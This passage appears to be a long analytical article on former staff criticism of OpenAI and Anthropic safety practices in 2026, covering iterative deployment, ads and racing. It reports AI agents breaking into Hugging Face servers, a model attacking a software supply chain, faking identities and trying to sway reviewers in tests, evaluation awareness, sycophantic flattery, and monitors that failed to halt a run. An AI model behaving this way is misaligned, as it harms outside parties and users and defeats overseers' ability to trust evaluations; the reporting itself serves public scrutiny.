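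By Marshall's account, Robinson joined in 2023 sceptical of both grand promises about AI and predictions of doom. Three years later, he was no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong. This makes him more persuasive than someone who arrived expecting disaster. But Marshall wondered whether Robinson had absorbed some of his employer's assumptions, especially in the way he talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

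He doesn't seem to have been planning his exit for long. On 10 September he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency, according to 新智元.

### The argument and its weakest step

Robinson accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". His case for stopping has four steps:

1. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI learns about many faults by letting them happen and then improving its safeguards.
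2. The approach therefore "guarantees periodic failures".
3. "The scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable."
4. Eventually a failure will be too serious to undo, and there will be no next version in which to fix it.

OpenAI would probably accept the first step of the argument as describing what it does. The second is slightly too strong, because releasing a model in stages doesn't create faults, and a flawed model causes a smaller failure if it reaches a thousand people before it reaches a million. A weaker version still holds, because no lab's tests find every fault, and a company that relies on real use to reveal the rest has to expect some failures.

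The third step depends on how quickly failures become rarer and how quickly the damage from each one grows. Suppose each new version of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, fails half as often as the last because its makers learn from every failure, but each failure does three times as much damage. Expected damage then rises by half with every version, even though the safety team can truthfully report that failures are getting rarer. If the damage from each failure grew by only half, expected damage would fall by a quarter per version, and trial and error would be working. No lab appears to have published its actual rates.

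Without the fourth step, the argument supports spending more on safeguards and repairing them faster, but not giving up the method. Societies tolerate periodic failures in many useful technologies. 新智元 gives the examples of AI agents that hold a hospital's computers to ransom or knock out a power grid. People could die in either case, but engineers would restore the systems and the company could still change its safeguards. Robinson's argument requires a failure after which nobody can correct anything, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system.

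There is no example of that yet, so he relies on expert judgement. He quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI. On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and its Safety and Security Committee. On joining, Christiano wrote that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a serious risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

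Christiano is giving his opinion, and other researchers think such fears are overblown. But OpenAI can't easily dismiss the premise as outside alarmism when it has just appointed someone who holds it to its safety committee. Christiano's phrase "very near future" matters as much as his word "irreversible". If the first unrecoverable failure were ten years away, and a lab could tell when it was getting close, the lab could reasonably keep learning from its mistakes for another nine years.

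### The incidents behind the essay

Robinson's best-confirmed example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had let a group of AI agents loose by mistake. The company doesn't dispute that its agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The next example is more damaging because, according to 新智元, OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, and they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

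That figure is the easiest detail in the essay to check, since OpenAI's logs should show when the alarm went off and when the run ended. In response, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A company would take these steps if its security and monitoring had been too weak, but the statement neither confirms nor denies the delay.

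The alarm couldn't stop the run, perhaps because nobody had thought of connecting the two, or perhaps because somebody had decided against it, since every false alarm would interrupt expensive training. The second explanation would lend much more support to the charge that commercial aims came first. A design document or a message between engineers could show which explanation is right.

Robinson also mentioned Anthropic, which had admitted that a configuration error switched off its own safeguards. He may have been referring to a post about improving alignment and security practices at the company, which Anthropic published on 31 August, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026). The example extends his complaint beyond OpenAI, but it also weakens his title, because OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation if the lab that presents itself as the careful one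 made a similar kind of mistake.

His last piece of evidence is that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown, or helping a financial system grow without a crash. He would not have met everyone at a large company, and OpenAI could refute the implication that it lacks such people by naming a few. Still, he oversaw the safety reports, which is roughly where one would expect to find them, so it is telling if he never met one.

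Together, the incidents are good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence that product launches caused it. The agents that reached Hugging Face were in a test, and the model that set off the alarm was still in training. No customer was using either, so these weren't failures of a product that OpenAI had released too early.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI falls short of the care he thinks necessary because it "sprints from one launch to the next", and that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes. This is plausible, since engineers preparing a launch can't redesign safeguards at the same time, and Robinson saw a dozen launches up close. But it is his judgement, and neither Reuters nor Constantin reports him naming any launch for which OpenAI dropped a test, or any safeguard it postponed to meet a date.

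Robinson doesn't accuse his former colleagues of greed either. They "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule. That view is striking because he drafted the rules. It is also hard to test, for the same reason as Jan Leike's 2024 remark about safety culture, although Robinson offered more to support it.

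### OpenAI's case for learning from use

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it works this way. The company used to imagine AGI arriving in a single leap, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were right, people could learn little from today's models and could only rehearse for the leap. OpenAI says this thinking led it to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of malicious use. It now considers that level of caution disproportionate to what such systems could do.

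It now expects a long run of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as "just one point" among them. On this view, each model resembles the one before it, so the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system".

This directly answers Robinson's fourth step. If progress is smooth, small failures give warning of large ones, and a lab that studies them will have its defences ready in time. The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from one model apply to the next. They apply well when the next model makes the same kinds of mistakes with somewhat more power, but badly when it gains an ability that makes an old safeguard useless, such as getting past the barrier that held its predecessor. A model can gain such an ability from one version to the next even when test scores rise smoothly.

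OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* gives the best example in the company's favour. OpenAI had let a limited number of its staff use a model trained to work on hard, open-ended problems for long stretches. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access.

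OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to behave better over long tasks and changed how it monitored them. It had previously judged each action separately, but now it also asked "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" For example, an agent might copy a file, compress it and open a connection to an outside server. Each action may be allowed, but together they could amount to a leak. OpenAI found that when the model did better on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. The company restored limited access and concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

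This episode looks like trial and error done properly, though Robinson could cite it as evidence for his side, since the tests failed and it took real incidents to reveal that. A small group of employees ran into the failures, the company stopped quickly, and the tests improved in a way that probably no amount of thinking in advance would have achieved. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI learned from a failure that harmed another company, which hadn't agreed to take part.

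The number of people exposed matters for products too. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published by Stratechery the day after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage. Having that many users helps iterative deployment because a fault that affects one conversation in ten million will show up within days, but it also means that a fault affecting one in a thousand will have reached a great many people before anyone can fix it.

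Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, replied to the essay that the philosophy might have made sense in 2020, in the days of GPT-3. By 2026, he said, people had linked many deaths to AI and the whole industry was heading towards risks on the scale of extinction. This is much harsher than anything in his resignation post. It also suggests a compromise that neither side has spelled out, in which a lab uses trial and error only for models whose worst failure is bearable. But the lab would have to judge the worst failure beforehand, and the long-running model shows how easily a lab's tests can miss one.

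### The pauses

In its reply to Robinson, OpenAI pointed to its pauses in training and its willingness to hold back models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", according to The Express Tribune. In the statement, the spokesperson didn't say which training runs the company had paused or for how long.

OpenAI is known to have stopped or slowed down several times, but these cases don't all count equally against Robinson. It paused the long-running model after the model had misbehaved, and the halted training run ended two and a half hours after an alarm. Both cases fit his description, because a company working by trial and error would also stop after an error. The delay of GPT-6 Astra in August and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence for the company, because evaluations prompted both before the public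 had the models.

Robinson wants AI companies to develop a better science of safety before they build much more capable systems, and none of these quite meets that request. The most convincing reply would be an example of OpenAI refusing to start a training run until it had shown that it could contain the resulting model.

Holding back a release also protects people less than it used to, because a model can do damage before customers get it, as one did during a test in July. Labs usually test risky behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep models away from real systems. On 29 October Sam Altman explained why sandboxing superhuman models is an unsolved safety problem, according to Cheeky Pint's summary in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). If he is right, labs can no longer count on containing their worst mistakes during testing, and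 OpenAI's promise to hold back models covers only part of the danger.

A lab that waits for a finished science of safety would also delay the defences that AI could provide. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to guard against rogue agents as they act. But he added that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", and called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. He wrote this about a month before the essay. He and Robinson hardly differ on the principle, but they disagree about whether OpenAI was following it.

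### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

Robinson instead wants AI companies to borrow from industries that must prevent disasters rather than learn from them. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

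Adding safeguards reduces risk far less when a single fault can disable several of them. Suppose Heron's makers protect a training run with a sealed network, an automatic shut-off and an engineer on watch, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in a million. But suppose a single settings file controls both the network and the shut-off. One wrong line disables both, leaving only the engineer, who has a one in a hundred chance of missing the problem. Much of the slow planning in a nuclear plant goes into finding shared weaknesses of this kind.

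Two of Robinson's examples are failures that a nuclear engineer would recognise at once. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when readings go out of range, rather than only sounding an alarm. A well-designed plant also shouldn't lose its safeguards because somebody entered the wrong setting. An AI lab could fix either problem without any new discovery, which makes it harder to excuse them as an unavoidable part of working at the frontier.

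But the comparison has a serious weakness. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick because they understand the physics and have watched thousands of valves. Unlike a valve, a capable AI agent might look for a way round the other safeguards. The failures would then no longer be independent, because the same agent would be working on every barrier at once, and the one-in-a-million figure wouldn't hold. Models also change every few months, whereas a reactor runs on much the same design for decades, so a safety case for one model may be out of date by the next.

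Robinson seems to see this, because he recommends the new science as well as borrowed procedures. That science should ensure that models make safe choices even when nobody is watching. He wrote that a company can't be sure a model is good because it scores well on safety tests, since the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere.

新智元 backs this up with results from the UK AI Security Institute's September tests of GPT-6 Astra. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the model launched an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It planted malicious code in 29.2 percent of the tests, created false identities in 33.1 percent and tried to influence human reviewers in 24.6 percent. It often reasoned that the environment was a simulation. It is unclear from these percentages whether the model attacked only because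 it thought nothing was real or would do the same to real targets.

Good behaviour is just as difficult to interpret. Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, concluded that Astra's good behaviour didn't prove whether it was aligned, because the model was so aware of being tested and the time for evaluating it was so short. More time would help, but it would do little about that awareness. Staff at a nuclear plant might also act more safely during an inspection, but the reactor itself doesn't run any differently.

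Robinson wrote that he wanted to discuss something deeper than particular rules or new laws, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Yet in the interview with Klein he argued that government regulation is necessary, with a framework like those for nuclear power and aviation. The two positions are consistent if, as 新智元 reports, he believes that the push for safety has to come from outside the companies. A regulator can't order a lab to have a careful culture, but it could require the lab to demonstrate, before a training run begins, that the alarm stops the model.

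Marshall found this very reasonable, although he doubts that "alignment" is a coherent idea. He agreed that there was a lot of dangerous or reckless behaviour at the labs. He thought the government should respond in much the same way whether the technology itself is dangerous or the teams are just sloppy.

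## Advertising, engagement and looser restrictions in products

The failures that David Robinson described happened in tests and training and involved no customers. Once a chatbot is on sale, commercial pressure can affect its safeguards more directly, because the company sees every day which changes make people use the product more. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig both wrote about OpenAI's products in The New York Times after leaving the company. The best evidence, however, is OpenAI's own explanation, in May 2025, of why it had released an update that users liked even though some of its testers didn't like it.

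### How a safeguard comes to look like a loss

Software companies often judge a change with an A/B test, in which two groups of users get different versions and the company compares what they do. Suppose the makers of Heron want to test a safeguard that interrupts long conversations with people who seem distressed and suggests they call a friend. They switch it on for 100,000 users and leave it off for another 100,000. After two weeks, the first group has sent 5 percent fewer messages than the second, and everyone on the team can see the difference.

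Suppose also that, without the safeguard, one user in a million would be seriously harmed in those two weeks. In a group of 100,000, the expected number of cases is 0.1, so most likely nobody in either group is harmed. The safeguard could prevent every such case and the test would still show only the lost messages. If Heron had 500 million users, 500 people would be harmed every two weeks at the same rate.

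A team can make the wrong decision about a safeguard even if nobody on it is greedy, because whoever defends the safeguard has to weigh a measured loss against a harm that hasn't shown up in the data.

Advertising can add to the problem because each further question is another chance to show an ad, so the company gains directly from more use. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats more uses more computing power but pays nothing extra. A free user without ads costs the company money, though it may hope to sell that person a subscription later. A company that plans to be around for decades also has good commercial reasons to protect its users' trust, but it takes longer to measure trust than to count messages.

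### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional over-reliance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

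The trouble began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the model is then adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

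An invented example shows how that can change a model's character. A user says they plan to quit work and put all their savings into a restaurant. One possible answer is frank about the risks, and the other calls the plan inspired. The table shows each answer's score out of ten when the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total and when it counts for half.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, thumbs count for 20% | Total, thumbs count for 50% |
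|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The two answers have the same scores in both cases, but the flattering one wins once the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for enough. OpenAI gave no weights in its account, but it said that the changes had together weakened the main signal "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

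Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it in the launch process.

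The company wrote that it had decided to launch despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users, and that "this was the wrong call". It didn't name the people who made the decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake in the episode was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

This case closely resembles the Heron example. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which a flattering model can improve. It had no good measure of how flattery affects someone who is angry or unwell. OpenAI's blocking safety tests, which could stop a launch, mostly looked for harm by malicious users rather than harm to someone like a lonely person asking for reassurance.

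The case still does not show that OpenAI put money before safety. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, and the testers' complaint was vague enough that a reasonable manager might have discounted it. OpenAI also reversed the decision quickly, although a company that cared only about approval scores would have had a reason to keep the update. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

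OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's impression. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with that promise, but it was an easier decision because a model that tries to deceive researchers is far more alarming than one that praises a bad business plan.

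### What the admission adds

Hitzig later made a similar accusation in an essay. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she wrote that OpenAI was already optimising for user engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. On its own, this would be one former employee's account, and she may have seen only part of the decision.

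OpenAI has confirmed much of the charge about flattery in the April update. Its account is credible because it had the training records, test results and testers' comments, and no reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Former staff often have to argue that a warning existed at all, but here the company has conceded that there was one and that it launched anyway. The only remaining dispute is over how serious the warning was and why OpenAI discounted it.

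An admission is less reliable about motives, because the company decides what to include. OpenAI didn't publish the A/B results or the testers' comments, so outsiders can't tell how strong either was. The company said it had misread the evidence when it made the decision. That explanation is more flattering than a desire for growth, but it may also be true.

### Steven Adler and the return of erotica

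Companies can also drop a restriction on purpose. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Rivals, including Elon Musk's xAI, had already introduced more sexually explicit material. OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time over "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which people seem to lose touch with reality while talking to a chatbot.

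Adler led safety-related research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. According to the web portal GMX, he recalled that the company had responded to an earlier problem by banning erotic content across its platforms. He thought this problem showed that nobody really understands how to point AI systems reliably in a chosen direction. Altman now said better safety tools and moderation made it possible to lift the ban. Adler asked whether the public had any basis for believing this or simply had to "take the AI companies at their word". He also thought it was the wrong time to add a "sexual charge" to conversations with chatbots, when so many users seemed to be struggling with their mental health.

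Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI published figures on users' mental health on 27 October, a day before The New York Times ran Adler's essay. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people.

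That is a lot of people, but the figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and "possible signs" will include false alarms. A single week's estimate also can't show that OpenAI had fixed anything, because 0.07 percent could be higher or lower than the share before the new safety tools. Answering Adler's question would take the same measurement, with the same definitions, from before and after the change. It would also take some evidence of how ChatGPT replied to these users, since people who show signs of crisis are counted even if ChatGPT replies well.

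Adler had left OpenAI many months before Altman's announcement, so he probably hadn't seen the new tools at work. This matters less than it would for most former employees, because he was asking the company for evidence of its own claim, which it was in a position to provide.

Altman's argument also deserves consideration, because erotica for adults is legal in many countries and a ban restricts everyone in order to protect a minority. Lifting the ban could be a sensible correction of an overcautious rule, even if it might also attract customers. The decision would support the charge if OpenAI had gone ahead despite its own data showing that vulnerable users were likely to suffer, but nothing in Adler's quoted remarks shows that this happened.

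### Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Hitzig resigned the same day, and two days later SiliconANGLE reported on her guest essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She wrote that she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in money. She was worried about the material OpenAI would place ads alongside.

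Hitzig argued that ChatGPT's users have created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". They tell it about medical fears, troubled relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they assume it has "no ulterior agenda". An advertiser on an ordinary website may be able to guess from someone's clicks that they are worried about their marriage, but a user may have told a chatbot the whole story, including what they fear most, and the chatbot can reply. She feared that a company with this material and a need for advertising revenue would end up manipulating people.

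Hitzig's main evidence was Facebook's history. In its early days Facebook promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies. Those promises didn't last, and she pointed to a Federal Trade Commission investigation that exposed the company's privacy practices. She expected OpenAI to go the same way. She thought its first ads would probably follow the company's rules but that later ones wouldn't, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Gizmodo reported that she also saw nothing that would hold OpenAI to its privacy promises in the long run, and that she thought it might already be retreating from earlier principles.

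Facebook's record is a documented precedent, but from another company. On the day SiliconANGLE covered the essay, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) published an interview with Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, who had helped build Facebook's advertising business. Simo said ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is trying to find. She also expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever".

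Someone who asks for a dinner recipe has already shown an interest in food, so a company can earn money by showing them a grocery ad without keeping them scrolling for an hour. But OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company chose ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. With the last two, OpenAI builds up a picture of each user over time, as Facebook does, although users can turn personalisation off. The Decoder's article also pointed out that even Google's search ads have become more intrusive over the years.

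Altman defended advertising as a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig called the choice between ads and excluding those people a false one, and proposed three alternatives:

- OpenAI could use profits from one service or group of customers, such as businesses, to pay for another.
- It could keep the ads but accept real oversight, "not a blog post of principles", from an independent body with power over how it uses data.
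- It could hand control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests.

Only the first would remove the incentive she was worried about, but it would be expensive. Business customers would in effect pay for hundreds of millions of free users, and a rival without that expense could charge them less. The second and third would leave the incentive in place but give someone outside the company a veto. SiliconANGLE wrote that the third might be wishful thinking, though The Decoder noted that Hitzig had a Swiss model for it.

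### OpenAI's rules and its advertising since

Simo had set out five principles for advertising three weeks before the launch, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising must serve OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible. Ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers and must carry a clear label. OpenAI will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads. Finally, OpenAI does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust and experience above revenue.

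The last principle is the most relevant to the charge, but it covers only time spent. A company could follow it and still try to increase how many messages people send or how many days they come back. In its 2025 A/B tests, OpenAI looked at "usage patterns", which could include either. If Hitzig is right that the company optimises for engagement, it may be doing so without breaking this promise.

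OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. These are two of the most reassuring protections, but they are not among its five principles, and OpenAI described both as applying "during our test". It could therefore relax them later without contradicting those principles.

OpenAI announced on 31 August 2026, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, that advertising had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described a flurry of new tools to attract advertisers. Some of the people building the advertising business now come from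 Meta, Facebook's parent company, which at least makes Hitzig's comparison harder to dismiss.

In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue from ChatGPT ads had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate projects a short period's revenue over a full year, so one taken just after a shopping holiday probably overstates what OpenAI will earn. Even the $2 billion rate is large, given that ChatGPT carried no ads in January.

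The ads have changed too. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad (announced in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it said it would test picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Neither format obviously breaks a rule. Simo had written in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions, and OpenAI says the picture ads carry a label and stay separate from the generated image.

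OpenAI may also have changed how it chooses ads. In February it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By October the system was running auctions, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Ad auctions commonly weigh relevance as well as price, so they needn't make the ads worse, but they do give OpenAI a way to earn more from the moments in a conversation that advertisers value most.

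OpenAI has offered a technical argument that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the company selects ads separately from the system that writes replies. A language model reads the chat and nominates possible ads, but a fault in the advertising service doesn't delay the answer. This separation makes it less likely that an advertiser could pay for favorable mentions in ChatGPT's replies.

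Keeping the ad system separate from the model doesn't rule out a slower kind of influence. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of its next model and one keeps people talking longer, so that they see more ads. If managers prefer that version, advertising has shaped the model's answers. OpenAI released the April 2025 update after a similar choice, based on users' approval rather than ad revenue. Outsiders would struggle to notice such influence. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't inspect the training to see whether someone has subtly adjusted the responses.

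In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It gave no numbers and didn't explain the measures, and the test was less than seven weeks old. Hitzig had predicted that the first ads would cause few problems and that trouble would come once the company depended on the money, so good early results are consistent with both her account and OpenAI's. No public evidence so far shows that OpenAI has broken any of its five principles, but ten months is too soon to judge her forecast.

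European law will soon provide a little of the outside scrutiny she asked for. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August, the same week OpenAI was bringing ads to 31 European countries. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, the company must publish a record of its ads there from January 2027, giving each ad's advertiser, targeting criteria and number of people reached. Researchers will be able to see whom advertisers tried to reach, but the listed contents don't include the conversations where the ads appeared.

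The designation has also left a gap in protection, because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The same European law bans using sensitive personal data to target ads, but Constantin notes that the ban applies to online platforms. OpenAI's own guardrails check whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive before an ad appears. A system that can recognise vulnerable users to keep ads away from them could also find them for advertisers, and for now users rely largely on OpenAI's promise that it won't.

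## Racing rivals to build stronger models

Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig criticised OpenAI's handling of a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. The criticism of Anthropic in 2026 was less about products than about staying ahead of competitors. Jacob Coxon accused the company of racing to build machines that are not yet for sale. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team there, wrote that its safety policies had given way to competitive pressure.

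A lab can race without launching anything. Suppose the makers of Heron finish a much stronger model and keep it for their own engineers, who use it to design the next one. There is no launch date to cut testing short, but the company may be taking a bigger risk than it would by selling a slightly better chatbot. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Conversely, a company could earn a great deal by filling an old model with advertising, without advancing the technology at all.

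A stronger model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the chips for the next training run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down. The company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. By late October it had filed its S-1, the registration document for a US share sale, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Someone who wants Anthropic to lead for the sake of safety would agree on many decisions with someone who cares about the share price, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

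### Sharma's unnamed pressures

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026, which he republished on Substack in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is often quoted as an early version of this complaint. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

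Sharma's letter gives no example of this and doesn't mention competitors, revenue or launches. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also praised his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, including deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Sharma's sentence about pressures has slight support from a footnote, in which he said he had written about the subject in more detail in two internal documents. One was on planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and the other on strengthening the safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. The documents may describe particular failures or only propose improvements. Anthropic could show which by releasing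 them with the trade secrets removed.

Fifteen days after Sharma's last day, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development. Nothing in Sharma's letter supports reading it as a warning about that decision. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains a promise not to use non-disparagement terms to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. That promise wouldn't release Sharma's documents, because a duty to keep papers confidential is a separate restriction.

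### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

Coxon was much blunter. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. A pretraining researcher sees how fast models are improving and how urgently the company treats the next training run, but is less likely to know whether the people testing models for bioweapons risks had enough time.

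*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the researcher's full statement, which mixes things he observed with predictions and moral judgements.

| What Coxon wrote | Kind of statement | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private | Observation | Accounts from other staff |
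| Many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the stakes | Observation, partly a judgement | An anonymous staff survey |
| People at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first | Observation | The company's own writing |
| AI will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight | Forecast | Only time |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | An agreed standard of responsible conduct |

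The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Revkin quotes, added that many of Coxon's colleagues talked about "crunchtime" and the "endgame". This helps illustrate the mood inside the labs, but Coxon didn't name a test that either company had dropped or a safeguard it had postponed, so his statement can't show that the race had already displaced any particular safety work. Even his harshest line, about "gambling with our lives", depends on a forecast, because the same conduct looks much less reckless if superhuman systems are decades away.

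He didn't think the race was inevitable. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, though he thought preventing a global race might require measures with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Neither company immediately answered Huamani, who noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei responded indirectly on television later that month. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) recounts that Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei insisted Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately. His original post supports him, since it accuses both companies in the same sentence.

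### The colleagues who agreed

Few statements in the whole dispute have public support from people still at the company, as Coxon's had from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks.

"Jacob is correct here," wrote Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreeing with the claim that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone. Nolan reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. That is a serious admission from someone in his position, but it doesn't show neglect. A lab can lack a solution because it gave the research too few resources or because the problem is extremely hard.

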